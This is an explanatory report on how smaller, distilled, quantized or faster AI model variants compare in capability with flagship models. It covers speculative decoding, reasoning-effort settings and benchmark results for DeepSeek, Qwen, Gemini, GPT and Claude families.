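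Reinforcement learning is one such source, because it rewards correct answers whether or not the teacher would have found them. A developer that trains a small model intensively on fixing software, for example, can make it better than a general-purpose teacher at that task, though still worse at others. Post-training can also lower some of the teacher's scores. During the last two stages of post-training for Qwen3-32B, its score on an internal test of tool use rose from 63.3 to 85.5, but its scores fell from 83.8 to 81.4 on AIME 2024 and from 68.4 to 65.7 on LiveCodeBench. The Qwen team suspects that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model on hard problems, and decided to accept this. A variant with a narrower purpose wouldn't have to give up performance on hard problems for the sake of range.

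Newer data and methods can matter more than size. Before post-training, Qwen3-32B beat Qwen2.5-72B, a previous-generation model with more than twice as many parameters, on 10 of 15 tests. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the small model V4-Flash also beat the larger, older V3.2 on a wide range of tests before post-training. These older models weren't necessarily the newer ones' teachers. But a teacher stops improving when its training ends, while a student trained later can use newer text, better methods and several teachers at once.

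A smaller model often has the chance to overtake the larger one because it is released later. It learns from the larger model, so it may come out weeks or months afterward, with whatever improvements the developer has made in the meantime. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, came out a month after Gemini 3 Pro and beat it on a coding benchmark. The lead may not last, because the developer can give the larger model the same improvements in its next update.

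### What a student tends to miss

Rare facts are hard to pass on because a teacher can only transfer those that come up in its answers, and a smaller student has less room to store them. In DeepSeek's tests before post-training, V4-Flash correctly answered 30.1 percent of the short factual questions in SimpleQA-Verified, and the much larger V4-Pro answered 55.2 percent. This comparison measures the effect of size rather than distillation, but it gives an idea of how much knowledge a teacher can have that a student lacks.

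Unfamiliar tasks are a problem too, because a student is trained on tasks its developer chose. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained small open models on answers written by ChatGPT. The students learned to imitate ChatGPT's confident style, and human raters thought their answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. But the students were right less often than ChatGPT, and they improved little or not at all on tests of tasks that the training answers hardly covered.

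This leads to a common objection to distilled models, which is that they look better on public benchmarks than they really are. If so, a student should be close to its teacher on well-known tests and further behind on new or unusual ones. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, allows a check. DeepSeek used text written by R1, which has 671 billion parameters, to train a 32-billion-parameter student, without any reinforcement learning afterward. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists scores for both:

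| Test | R1 | 32-billion student | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 97.3 | 94.3 | 3.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 7.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0 | 49.6 | 20.4 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 71.6 | 45.6 | 26.0 |
| AIME 2024 in 55 languages | 73.5 | 44.6 | 28.9 |

The objection looks right for this student. MATH-500 and AIME 2024 were public before DeepSeek released the two models, and AIME 2025 took place afterward. The gap on the newer exam is almost three times as large. Each exam has only 30 questions, so the particular questions could explain some of the increase, but the other tests show the same pattern. The translated exam is especially informative because it has the same problems as AIME 2024. R1 scored about 6 points lower on the translated version, and the student scored 28 points lower. The student could evidently do much of the mathematics, but only in the languages it had practiced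 in.

The Qwen3 student that learned from corrections to its own text doesn't have this weakness. Compared with Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-30B-A3B was 1.0 point behind on AIME 2024, 2.0 on AIME 2025, 1.1 on the translated exam and 0.6 on LiveBench. The comparison favors Qwen3, because AIME 2025 was already public when Alibaba released these models, and because the two Qwen3 models are almost the same size, whereas R1 is about 21 times as large as its student. Still, a distilled model can be more than a superficial imitation of its teacher, depending on how the developer trained it. A high score on an old benchmark isn't enough to show whether it is.

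### DeepSeek-V4-Flash

DeepSeek released preview versions of V4-Flash and V4-Pro on April 24, 2026. Flash has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion for each token, while Pro has 1.6 trillion and uses 49 billion (Dale, 2026, *DeepSeek V4正式版来了，新能力浮出水面，性价比之王开战*). On July 31 DeepSeek replaced the Flash preview with an official version that had the same structure and size but new post-training.

DeepSeek hasn't disclosed what it changed, but *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes the general method behind the V4 models. DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train more than ten specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding. It then merged them into one model by on-policy distillation, in which the relevant specialist corrects each of the model's answers. By this account, Flash's teachers were the specialists, so V4-Pro, the larger model in the family that Flash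 overtook, was not its teacher.

DeepSeek's *更新日志*, the company's change log, confirms the official Flash scores of 82.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a command line, and 54.4 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. It doesn't give the preview's scores. Those are in NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), whose table appears to contain DeepSeek's own figures:

| Test | Flash, April | Pro, April | Flash, July | Pro, August |
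|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 61.8 | 72.1 | 82.7 | 87.9 |
| DeepSWE | 7.3 | 12.8 | 54.4 | 62.7 |
| CyberGym | 38.7 | 52.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| NL2Repo | 39.4 | 38.5 | 54.2 | 61.5 |
| AutomationBench | 10.8 | 12.8 | 25.1 | 31.8 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 15.8 | 16.5 | 25.2 | 25.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 34.8 | 37.7 | 37.8 | 42.7 |

The July Flash beat the April Pro on all ten tests that NVIDIA lists, though by only a tenth of a point on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, when the models had no tools. Its lead lasted 13 days, until DeepSeek released the official V4-Pro on August 13, which beat the July Flash on all ten. When two previews or two official versions are compared, the larger model was ahead on every test in the table except NL2Repo in April.

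The four columns also show that, on DeepSWE, replacing the preview with the official version raised scores more than five times as much as choosing Pro over Flash. The change added 47.1 points to Flash's score and 49.9 to Pro's. Pro led Flash by 5.5 points in April and by 8.3 once both had their official versions.

On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, the new release raised Flash's score by only 3.0 points, about as much as Flash had trailed Pro by in April. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) summarizes DeepSeek's own account of the Flash family, in which Flash came close to Pro in reasoning when given more time to think, but still trailed it on some knowledge-heavy tasks and some complex tasks with tools. The July post-training greatly improved Flash's tool use but probably improved its knowledge much less, as one would expect if knowledge depends mainly on model size.

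DeepSeek's scores may exaggerate the improvement. The company tested the official Flash on public coding tasks at the highest reasoning effort, using its own harness, and Dale suggests the harness may account for part of the gain. DeepSeek's notes don't explain how it tested the previews. Both previews did very badly on DeepSWE, where GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese developer, scored 46.2. The previews may have had trouble with the test's format or tools, in which case the jump from 7.3 to 54.4 would overstate how much better Flash had become at programming.

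Independent tests showed a smaller gain, but the new Flash still scored higher than Pro. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, Flash rose from 40 to 50 points, while the Pro version then available had 44. The index combines nine tests, so better tool use raises it less than it raises a DeepSWE score. The July Flash therefore seems to have been more capable overall than the April Pro.

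Customers could easily have missed the change, because programs that requested "deepseek-v4-flash" received the new model without any change to their code, while DeepSeek's app and website kept the old one. The next Flash model, V4.1-Flash, came out in September with 552 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the previous Flash, according to Franzen's launch report in VentureBeat.

This matters for safety. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws in software. In spring, a safety team could have tested V4-Pro and treated its score of 52.7 as an upper limit for the smaller model. That limit would have been correct for the Flash version of the time, which scored 38.7. The Flash version from July 31 has the same name, size and architecture, but it scores 24 points above that limit.

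## How a model is made faster, and what that costs in capability

A company can make a model faster without making it less capable by running the same parameters on better hardware. If the company instead has the model reason less before it answers, the model can lose most of its score on hard problems. You can't tell which of these happened just from knowing that one version is faster than another.

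### Faster hardware and paid fast modes

A faster chip does the same arithmetic for each token in less time. A company can also give faster answers by processing fewer requests together, which costs more per request. Neither changes the model's parameters, so neither should change what it can do. The exact wording of an answer may still vary, because chips round intermediate results and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. This shouldn't make the answers worse on average.

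In its launch post for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes priority processing in its API (the service through which other programs use its models) and a fast mode in Codex only as ways to get more speed. It also assumed in its own testing that running the model faster doesn't change its capability. It ran ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, on an early version of its API that responds faster than the public one. It then converted the recorded times to the public API's speed but didn't adjust the scores, which makes sense only if the model is equally capable on both. Outsiders can't confirm that a fast mode changes only speed, because a company could also store the model's parameters less precisely in that mode.

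When a test has a time limit, a faster service can raise a model's score because the model gets more done before time runs out. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 24.9 percent of ExploitGym in two hours and 33.7 percent in six. After OpenAI converted the run times to public API speeds, some runs appeared to have exceeded the limit, so a customer using that API might not have finished them in time.

The time limit also affects comparisons within the family. OpenAI's results table lists Sol's six-hour score of 33.7 percent and the older GPT-5.5's two-hour score of 15.1 percent. It lists Terra at 23.2 percent and Luna at 12.4 percent without giving a time limit for either. Terra was 10.5 points behind Sol if both had six hours, but only 1.7 points behind if both had two.

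### Speculative decoding

Some fast services use a small model to speed up a large one without changing the large one's abilities. A large model often spends more time moving its parameters out of memory than calculating with them, and it has to move them again for every token it writes. But it can check several tokens proposed by the small model in about the time it takes to write one.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, use this to have a small draft model propose the next few tokens. The large model then computes its own probabilities at all of those positions at once. Call the large model's probability for a token p and the draft model's q. The program goes through the proposed tokens in order:

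1. It keeps a token with probability min(1, p/q). If the large model gives the token at least as high a probability as the draft model did, the program always keeps it.
2. If it rejects a token, it throws away the rest of the draft and picks a replacement. To do this, it computes p − q for every possible token, sets negative results to zero, scales the others so that they add up to 1, and draws a token with those probabilities.
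3. If it keeps the whole draft, it adds one more token from the large model.

The final text follows the large model's probabilities exactly. Suppose the only possible next words are "tea" and "coffee":

| | tea | coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Large model's probability, p | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Draft model's probability, q | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Proposed and kept | 0.9 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.6 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Chosen as a replacement | 0 | 0.3 |
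| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The draft model proposes "tea" too often, so the program keeps it only two thirds of the time, which makes the overall chance of a rejection 0.3. The large model's probability is 0.3 lower than the draft model's for "tea" and 0.3 higher for "coffee", so the replacement is always "coffee". The final probabilities of the two words therefore match the large model's.

The proof for any number of tokens follows the same steps. The chance that the draft model proposes a token and the program keeps it is q × min(1, p/q), which equals min(p, q). The overall chance of a rejection equals the sum of the positive values of p − q, which is also the number the program divides by when it scales them. The two cancel, so replacements add max(0, p − q) to each token's probability:

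$$\min(p,q) + \max(0,\,p-q) = p$$

A poor draft model therefore makes the process slower, but it doesn't make the answers worse. If the program keeps each proposed token with probability α, independently of the others, and the draft model proposes γ tokens at a time, the average number of tokens per run of the large model is

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

With an acceptance rate (α) of 0.8 and five proposed tokens, each run of the large model yields 3.69 tokens on average. The method requires about 1.6 times as much arithmetic in this case, because the large model also checks tokens that the program discards. It therefore helps most when the processor has spare capacity.

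Leviathan and colleagues tested speculative decoding on an 11-billion-parameter model with a 77-million-parameter draft model. Translation from English to German ran 2.6 times as fast when the larger model chose words at random according to its probabilities, and 3.4 times as fast when it always chose the most likely word. The larger model accepted more proposals from an 800-million-parameter draft model, but that draft model took longer to produce them, so translation ran only 1.4 and 1.7 times as fast, respectively.

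Later methods produce the drafts differently. The 2024 survey *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* compares five of these methods with the original on a 33-billion-parameter model. On one set of tasks, the original method made the model 1.79 times as fast, and the later ones made it between 1.45 and 2.81 times as fast.

The guarantee holds only if the company follows the rule exactly. Leviathan and colleagues also describe a lenient version of the rule, which is faster because it accepts more of the draft, but it can change the answers. A customer usually can't tell which version a company uses.

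### Quantization

Quantization changes the model because it rounds the parameters. Developers commonly train and store each parameter in 16 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so a quantization program divides the parameters into groups, gives each group a scale, and stores each parameter as a small whole number to multiply by that scale.

Take a group of four parameters whose largest is 0.70. If the whole numbers run from −7 to 7, the scale is 0.70 divided by 7, or 0.1. With 8 bits the whole numbers can run from −127 to 127, so the steps are much finer:

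| Original | After 8-bit rounding | After 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.7 |
| −0.31 | −0.309 | −0.3 |
| 0.12 | 0.121 | 0.1 |
| 0.04 | 0.039 | 0.0 |

One unusually large parameter can make the others in its group less accurate. If the first were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the 4-bit scale would be 1.0 and the other three would all be rounded to zero. Good methods avoid this by keeping the groups small or by storing the largest values separately.

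The parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The 4-bit version can also generate text faster, because reading parameters from memory is often the slowest step.

In 2024 Abhinav Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft showed that quantization can change many of a model's answers while its benchmark score stays about the same. Some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and they called these changes flips. The stable scores that developers often cite in defense of quantization can therefore be misleading. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. After quantization it gets 50 of those wrong, but it gets 48 others right that it had missed before. Its score falls by only 0.2 points, although 98 answers have flipped.

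Quantization flipped answers more often on questions where the original model had been nearly undecided between two answers. Quantized models with many flips also did worse in open-ended conversation. If a model picks its words with some randomness, some answers will change between any two runs, so a fair count has to subtract the flips between two runs of the original.

In 2025, Ruikang Liu and colleagues tested how using fewer bits per number affects open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. A small error early in such a model's long solution can spoil the rest. They found almost no loss in accuracy with 8 bits for both the parameters and the intermediate results, or with 4 bits for the parameters and 16 for the intermediate results. With fewer bits than that, accuracy could fall substantially, depending on the model and the difficulty of the task.

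In 2025, Anmol Mekala and colleagues tested five quantization methods on five ordinary open models. The 8-bit methods lowered accuracy by about 0.8 percent on average, but some 4-bit methods lowered it by up to 59 percent on tasks with long inputs. The loss also depended on the model. With the same 4-bit method on the same task, Llama-3.1 70B lost 32 percent while Qwen-2.5 72B lost little accuracy. It's therefore reasonable to assume that an 8-bit version is about as capable as the original, but a 4-bit version needs its own test.

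Quantization can also reduce the knowledge a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li quantized the models behind their estimate of 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. The 8-bit versions kept the full 2 bits, while the 4-bit versions kept about 0.7. These models had learned about as many facts as they could store, so a model further from its limit might lose less.

A developer can avoid much of the damage by training the model with the rounding already in place. OpenAI did this in post-training for its open GPT-OSS models, which store most of their parameters at a little over 4 bits each. For those models, 4-bit storage isn't a sign of a degraded copy.

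### Active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model is fast because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Many of its layers contain separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router chooses a few of them for each token. The number of parameters used for one token, called the active count, is 4.6 percent of the total for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 3.1 percent for V4-Pro.

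The number of active parameters determines how much arithmetic each token takes, and the total number determines how much memory the model needs. Neither is a good measure of capability on its own. Knowledge seems to depend mostly on the total. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a mixture-of-experts model that used 8.8 percent of its parameters for each token, and it stored only about 1.3 times less knowledge per parameter than a model that used all of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses a tenth as many parameters per token as Qwen3-32B but mostly scored within 3 points of it, so having few active parameters may reduce capability only slightly.

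Developers normally train a model this way from the start, rather than converting a finished model as they do with quantization, so there is usually no slower original to compare it with. Someone who judges only by its speed could easily mistake a very large model for a small one.

### Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort mainly affects how many tokens a model writes, whereas the methods so far affect how quickly it writes each one. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-5.6 Sol at six effort settings, from no reasoning to "max". All six have the same price per token and similar speeds, from 104 to 122 tokens a second. A low setting gives an answer sooner because the model writes less before it answers.

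A model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, so working through a long problem takes many tokens. Extra tokens also let it check its work and try another approach. Its score therefore usually rises with effort and then levels off, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes for the models it tests. It levels off partly because more reasoning can't fix some of the remaining failures, such as those caused by a fact the model never learned. This is why OpenAI's July system card for GPT-5.6 reports curves across effort settings instead of single scores.

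How much a model's score falls at lower effort depends on the task. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks in 55 fields, OpenAI reports that Sol beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 13.1 points at its best and by 11.4 at medium effort, so reducing the effort lowered Sol's score by only 1.7 points. Fable 5 scored 40.5, which puts Sol at about 51.9 at medium effort, still ahead of the scores OpenAI lists for Terra (50.4) and Luna (50.3).

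The curve can be much steeper. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the flagship's score at every setting, in two harnesses:

| Effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard ($ thousand) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousand) |
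|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. Astra scored more than three times as high in this harness at max effort as at low effort. But it also scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little, so more reasoning didn't always raise the score. The run with no reasoning cost almost twice as much as the one at max effort, probably because the model needed more moves when it planned less.

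The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. In that harness, effort hardly affected scores. This may be because the model no longer had to redo its reasoning on every turn, or because scores so close to 100 percent have little room to rise. In either case, an effort curve measured in one harness may look very different in another.

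If a flagship's score rises steeply with reasoning effort, a variant at high effort can beat the flagship at low effort. On the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, the flagship Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 40.1 percent with reasoning off, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, about an eighth of its size, scored 80.4 percent with reasoning on. The flagship scored 85.7 percent with reasoning on. Its score with reasoning off was therefore not an upper limit for the smaller model, which exceeded it by 40 points.

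The ranking of models from different developers can change in the same way. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's *Results*. That is under half of Astra's best score in the Standard harness, but well above the 17.5 percent Astra scored at low effort. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 in July, before it began reporting the second harness, so its score is probably comparable with Astra's.

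Other comparisons from the same list are less reliable. The list puts GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper model, at 96.37 percent without naming a harness, far above Astra's 62.7 percent. The gap probably comes from the choice of harness, because the same list puts the GPT-6 family, which includes Astra, at 99.95 percent.

### Effort and cost

Buyers can use effort to choose between models. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) gives these results at max effort:

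| Model | Intelligence Index | Cost per task | Coding Agent Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 | 80 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | $0.55 | 77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | $0.21 | 75 |

Terra gives up 4 points on the Intelligence Index and halves the cost. But Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) reports that for every Terra setting, some setting of Sol or Luna either scores higher at no extra cost or scores the same for less.

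Luna scores 51 points, below Terra's 55, so the better choice at that level must be Sol at reduced effort. Sol can therefore score at least 55 points for no more than $0.55 a task, about half its cost at max effort. A buyer who wants to spend less may do better by lowering the flagship's effort setting than by switching to a variant. This holds for the index as a whole, but Terra might still be the better buy for a particular job.

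OpenAI's charts also plot scores against estimated time and cost. OpenAI estimates time from the speed of its fast API but cost from its regular price, so a customer may not get both at once. In the August card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it tests safe behavior, such as refusing disallowed requests, at the lowest effort because most use is at that level. It tests capabilities at the highest effort to find an upper bound.

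### Several agents or attempts at once

A company can also use more computation by running several copies of the same model. OpenAI offers an "ultra" setting for GPT-5.6 Sol that coordinates four agents in parallel by default. OpenAI published scores for three tests: Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp (finding information on the web) and SEC-Bench Pro (finding and reproducing security flaws).

| Test | Sol | Sol ultra | Terra | Luna |
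|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8 | 91.9 | 87.4 | 84.7 |
| BrowseComp | 90.4 | 92.2 | 87.5 | 83.3 |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2 | 74.3 | 57.7 | 48.9 |

Ultra raised Sol's scores by 2 to 3 points. That is more than Sol's lead over Terra on Terminal-Bench, so four Terra agents might match one Sol agent there, although OpenAI gives no such result. On SEC-Bench Pro, Terra trails Sol by 13.5 points and would need a much larger gain. Parallel agents use more tokens, which the customer pays for, but OpenAI reports that they reached better results in less time.

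A simpler approach is to let a model attempt the same task several times and keep a successful result. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1-(1-s)^k$$

At launch, GPT-5.6 Luna cost a fifth as much per token as Sol. Suppose Luna solves a certain task 30 percent of the time, Sol solves it 60 percent of the time, and both use the same number of tokens. For the price of one Sol attempt, a customer can make five with Luna, which gives the less capable model an 83 percent chance of solving the task at least once.

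This depends on two assumptions. First, someone must be able to recognize the successful attempt, which is easy for a program that either runs or crashes but much harder for a business plan. Second, the attempts must be independent. If Luna's 30 percent means it always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven, repeated attempts don't help. Real models usually fall between that case and full independence.

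Tests differ in how they count repeated attempts, even within one system card. On CVE-Bench, a test of attacking web applications, OpenAI measures how consistently a model succeeds over three runs. On ExploitBench, which awards credit for each stage of an attack on a browser's JavaScript engine, OpenAI runs the model five times and counts every stage reached in any run. A variant that succeeds only occasionally would score poorly on CVE-Bench but could do much better on ExploitBench.

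## Where released smaller models fell behind, matched or beat the flagship

A flagship usually scores higher than the smaller models released with it, but its lead varies a lot by model family and task. Most of the smaller models that matched or beat a flagship came out after it, sometimes only a month later.

### Six pairs on medical questions

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 3,076 medical questions to a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. The questions came from four public benchmarks, and every model got the same prompts. The larger models scored 8.7 percentage points higher on average, with a wide spread:

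| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model | Larger model's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash, April 2026 | V4 Pro, April 2026 | 0.0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 9B, March 2026 | Qwen 3.7 Plus, June 2026 | 5.5 |
| Google | MedGemma 4B, May 2025 | MedGemma 27B, May 2025 | 6.6 |
| Mistral | Ministral 8B, December 2025 | Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | 10.4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-OSS 20B, August 2025 | GPT-5.6 Luna, July 2026 | 10.9 |
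| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024 | Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | 18.7 |

The average probably overstates the gap within a generation. In three of the pairs, the larger model is also three to eleven months newer, although Nananukul and Kejriwal describe the pairs as holding training roughly constant. The larger model leads by an average of 11.7 points in those three pairs and 5.7 in the three whose models came out together. Luna is also an odd choice for OpenAI's "larger" model, because it is the cheapest variant in its family. When Nananukul and Kejriwal replaced Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus with open models of known size, the average lead fell to 7.2 points. That figure is slightly too low, because the replacement Qwen model ran without reasoning while the smaller model in its pair ran with it.

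There are only six pairs, and the size gap varies widely between them. Mistral Large 3 has 84 times as many parameters as Ministral 8B, whereas DeepSeek's V4 Pro has less than six times as many as V4 Flash, so it isn't surprising that the Mistral pair is 10 points apart and the DeepSeek pair is level.

The choice of small model mattered more than the choice between small and large. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9 percent and Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5, a wider gap than between any small model and its larger partner. All six larger models beat the human experts' 87 percent, but only two of the smaller ones did.

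Multiple-choice questions may also make small models look better than they are. On the three benchmarks where a written answer makes sense, the larger models led by 10.1 points with the answer choices shown and by 13.4 points without them. The lead was larger without the choices in all six pairs.

Removing the answer choices increased Luna's lead over GPT-OSS 20B from 12.4 to 16.0 percentage points but reduced its advantage in odds. With choices, Luna gave 8.8 right answers for every wrong one and GPT-OSS 20B gave 3.4, a ratio of 2.6. Without them, Luna gave 1.9 and GPT-OSS 20B gave 1.0, a ratio of 1.9. Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge that, across all the pairs, the gap widens in percentage points but not in odds.

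### Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3

In Google's 2025 family, Gemini 2.5, the smaller Flash model fell behind the flagship, Pro, as is usual. Google DeepMind's *Hands-on with Gemini 2.5* puts Pro ahead in science, mathematics, programming and factual recall, often by more than 10 points.

The order was less clear in the next generation. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Gemini 3 Flash a month later. Google's launch post, *Gemini 3 Flash*, reports that Flash beat Pro on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems to fix, with a score of 78 percent. The post doesn't give Pro's score, but Codesota's *Gemini 3 Pro*, a page of collected benchmark results, lists it as 76.2 percent. The other Pro scores in the table come from Kellogg's *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (2025), which transcribes a card that had since gone offline. Flash's score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles,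 comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), the model card for its successor.

| Test (%) | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro | 3 Flash | 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0 | 21.6 | 33.7 | 37.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.8 | 86.4 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 48.9 | 59.6 | 78.0 | 76.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | – | – | 33.6 | 31.1 |

Flash's lead on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence that it was better at programming. The benchmark has 500 problems, so a lead of 1.8 points is nine problems. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that, of 138 audited problems that models often failed, at least 59.4 percent (about 82) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Different tests could therefore easily have put Pro ahead.

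A small outside test supported Google's claim. Kilo's *Gemini 3 Flash Outperforms Gemini 3 Pro in Coding Tests* tested both models on three programming jobs in Kilo's own coding tool. They tied on the first, and Flash won the others by 9 and 7 points. Flash averaged 90 percent and cost $0.17 in total, while Pro averaged 84.7 percent and cost $1.10. Most of the score difference came from Pro omitting required features, such as a limit on how often users can send requests. With only three jobs, one such omission can decide the result.

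Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) nevertheless calls Flash "less capable" than Pro. This may be true on average, but it isn't true of every task in the table.

### A newer variant against an older flagship

In May 2026 Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash without a matching Pro. Engadget's *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash rivals 'large flagship models' for coding* (2026) reports that Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for the following month and expected it to be better at deep reasoning. The Pro model was still overdue in July, according to Constantin's *Google launches Gemini 3.6 Flash and a Mythos rival* (2026). Google therefore compared its new Flash models with an older flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

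Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the July model card, adds a second Flash model to the comparison:

| Test (%) | 3.5 Flash | 3.6 Flash | 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 76.2 | 78.0 | 70.3 in May, 73.8 in July |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 55.1 | 58.7 | 54.2 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (longer programming tasks) | 37 | 49 | 12 |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 78.4 | 83.0 | 76.2 |
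| Finance Agent v2 (financial analysis) | 57.9 | – | 43.0 |
| MRCR v2, 128,000 tokens (long documents) | 77.3 | 91.8 | 84.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 40.2 | – | 44.4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 72.1 | – | 77.1 |

In the full May table, Gemini 3.5 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on 10 of the 13 results Google gives for both. It lost on ARC-AGI-2, Humanity's Last Exam and the shorter of two long-document tests. In July, 3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on all 10 results listed, but Google had left out ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Last Exam, so the table can't show whether the newer Flash had caught up on those two.

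Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from Google's lowest tier, matched the old flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on one benchmark but fell well behind on another. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* reports that both scored 54.2 percent on SWE-Bench Pro. On OSWorld-Verified, Flash-Lite scored 74.0 percent, about two points behind. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1 it scored 54 percent, almost 20 points below the July figure for 3.1 Pro. Someone who saw only the SWE-Bench Pro result could badly overestimate Flash-Lite.

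In autumn 2026, a cheaper Anthropic model was ahead of a more expensive one for about seven weeks, much as DeepSeek-V4-Flash had been ahead of V4-Pro for 13 days. Claude Fable 5.1, at $10 for input and $50 for output, scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in early September. The cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, scored 58 at its strongest setting. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 on November 9, which topped the index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) relays Anthropic's own figures for FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering test, on which Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 and Opus 5.5 scored 62.3.

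Haiku 5.5, the smallest Claude model of that autumn, shows no such reversal. 量子位's *Claude新Haiku发布！暴击GPT-6 Luna，比梁文谷还便宜，OpenAI只能送重置卡挽尊* (2026) judges that Haiku can't replace Sonnet, the next model up, though it reports that Haiku beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on every test in Anthropic's table.

From December 1, 2026, Google answers requests for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to TrustList's *Gemini API reroutes 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash calls from 1 December*.

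### Developers' tables and outside tests

Gemini 3.5 Flash looked weaker in outside tests than in Google's table. thezvi's blog review, *Gemini 3.5 Flash Looks Good For How Fast It Is*, collects several of these tests. Flash scored 55.3 on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with 57.2 for 3.1 Pro. It was slightly behind Pro in Arena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer, and far behind on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Flash also cost no less than Pro to run through Artificial Analysis' tests, despite its lower price per token.

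The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement. Google built 3.5 Flash mainly for long tasks with tools, and many of the tests in its table involve such tasks. Those tests are a fair guide for a buyer who wants that work done, but poor evidence that Flash had overtaken Pro in general.

Scores in one developer's table can also come from different sources. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Google (2026) ran the Flash models itself and took the other models' scores from the public leaderboard. Between May and July, the score listed for 3.1 Pro rose from 70.3 to 73.8 while the score for 3.5 Flash stayed at 76.2, so Flash's lead shrank from 5.9 points to 2.4.

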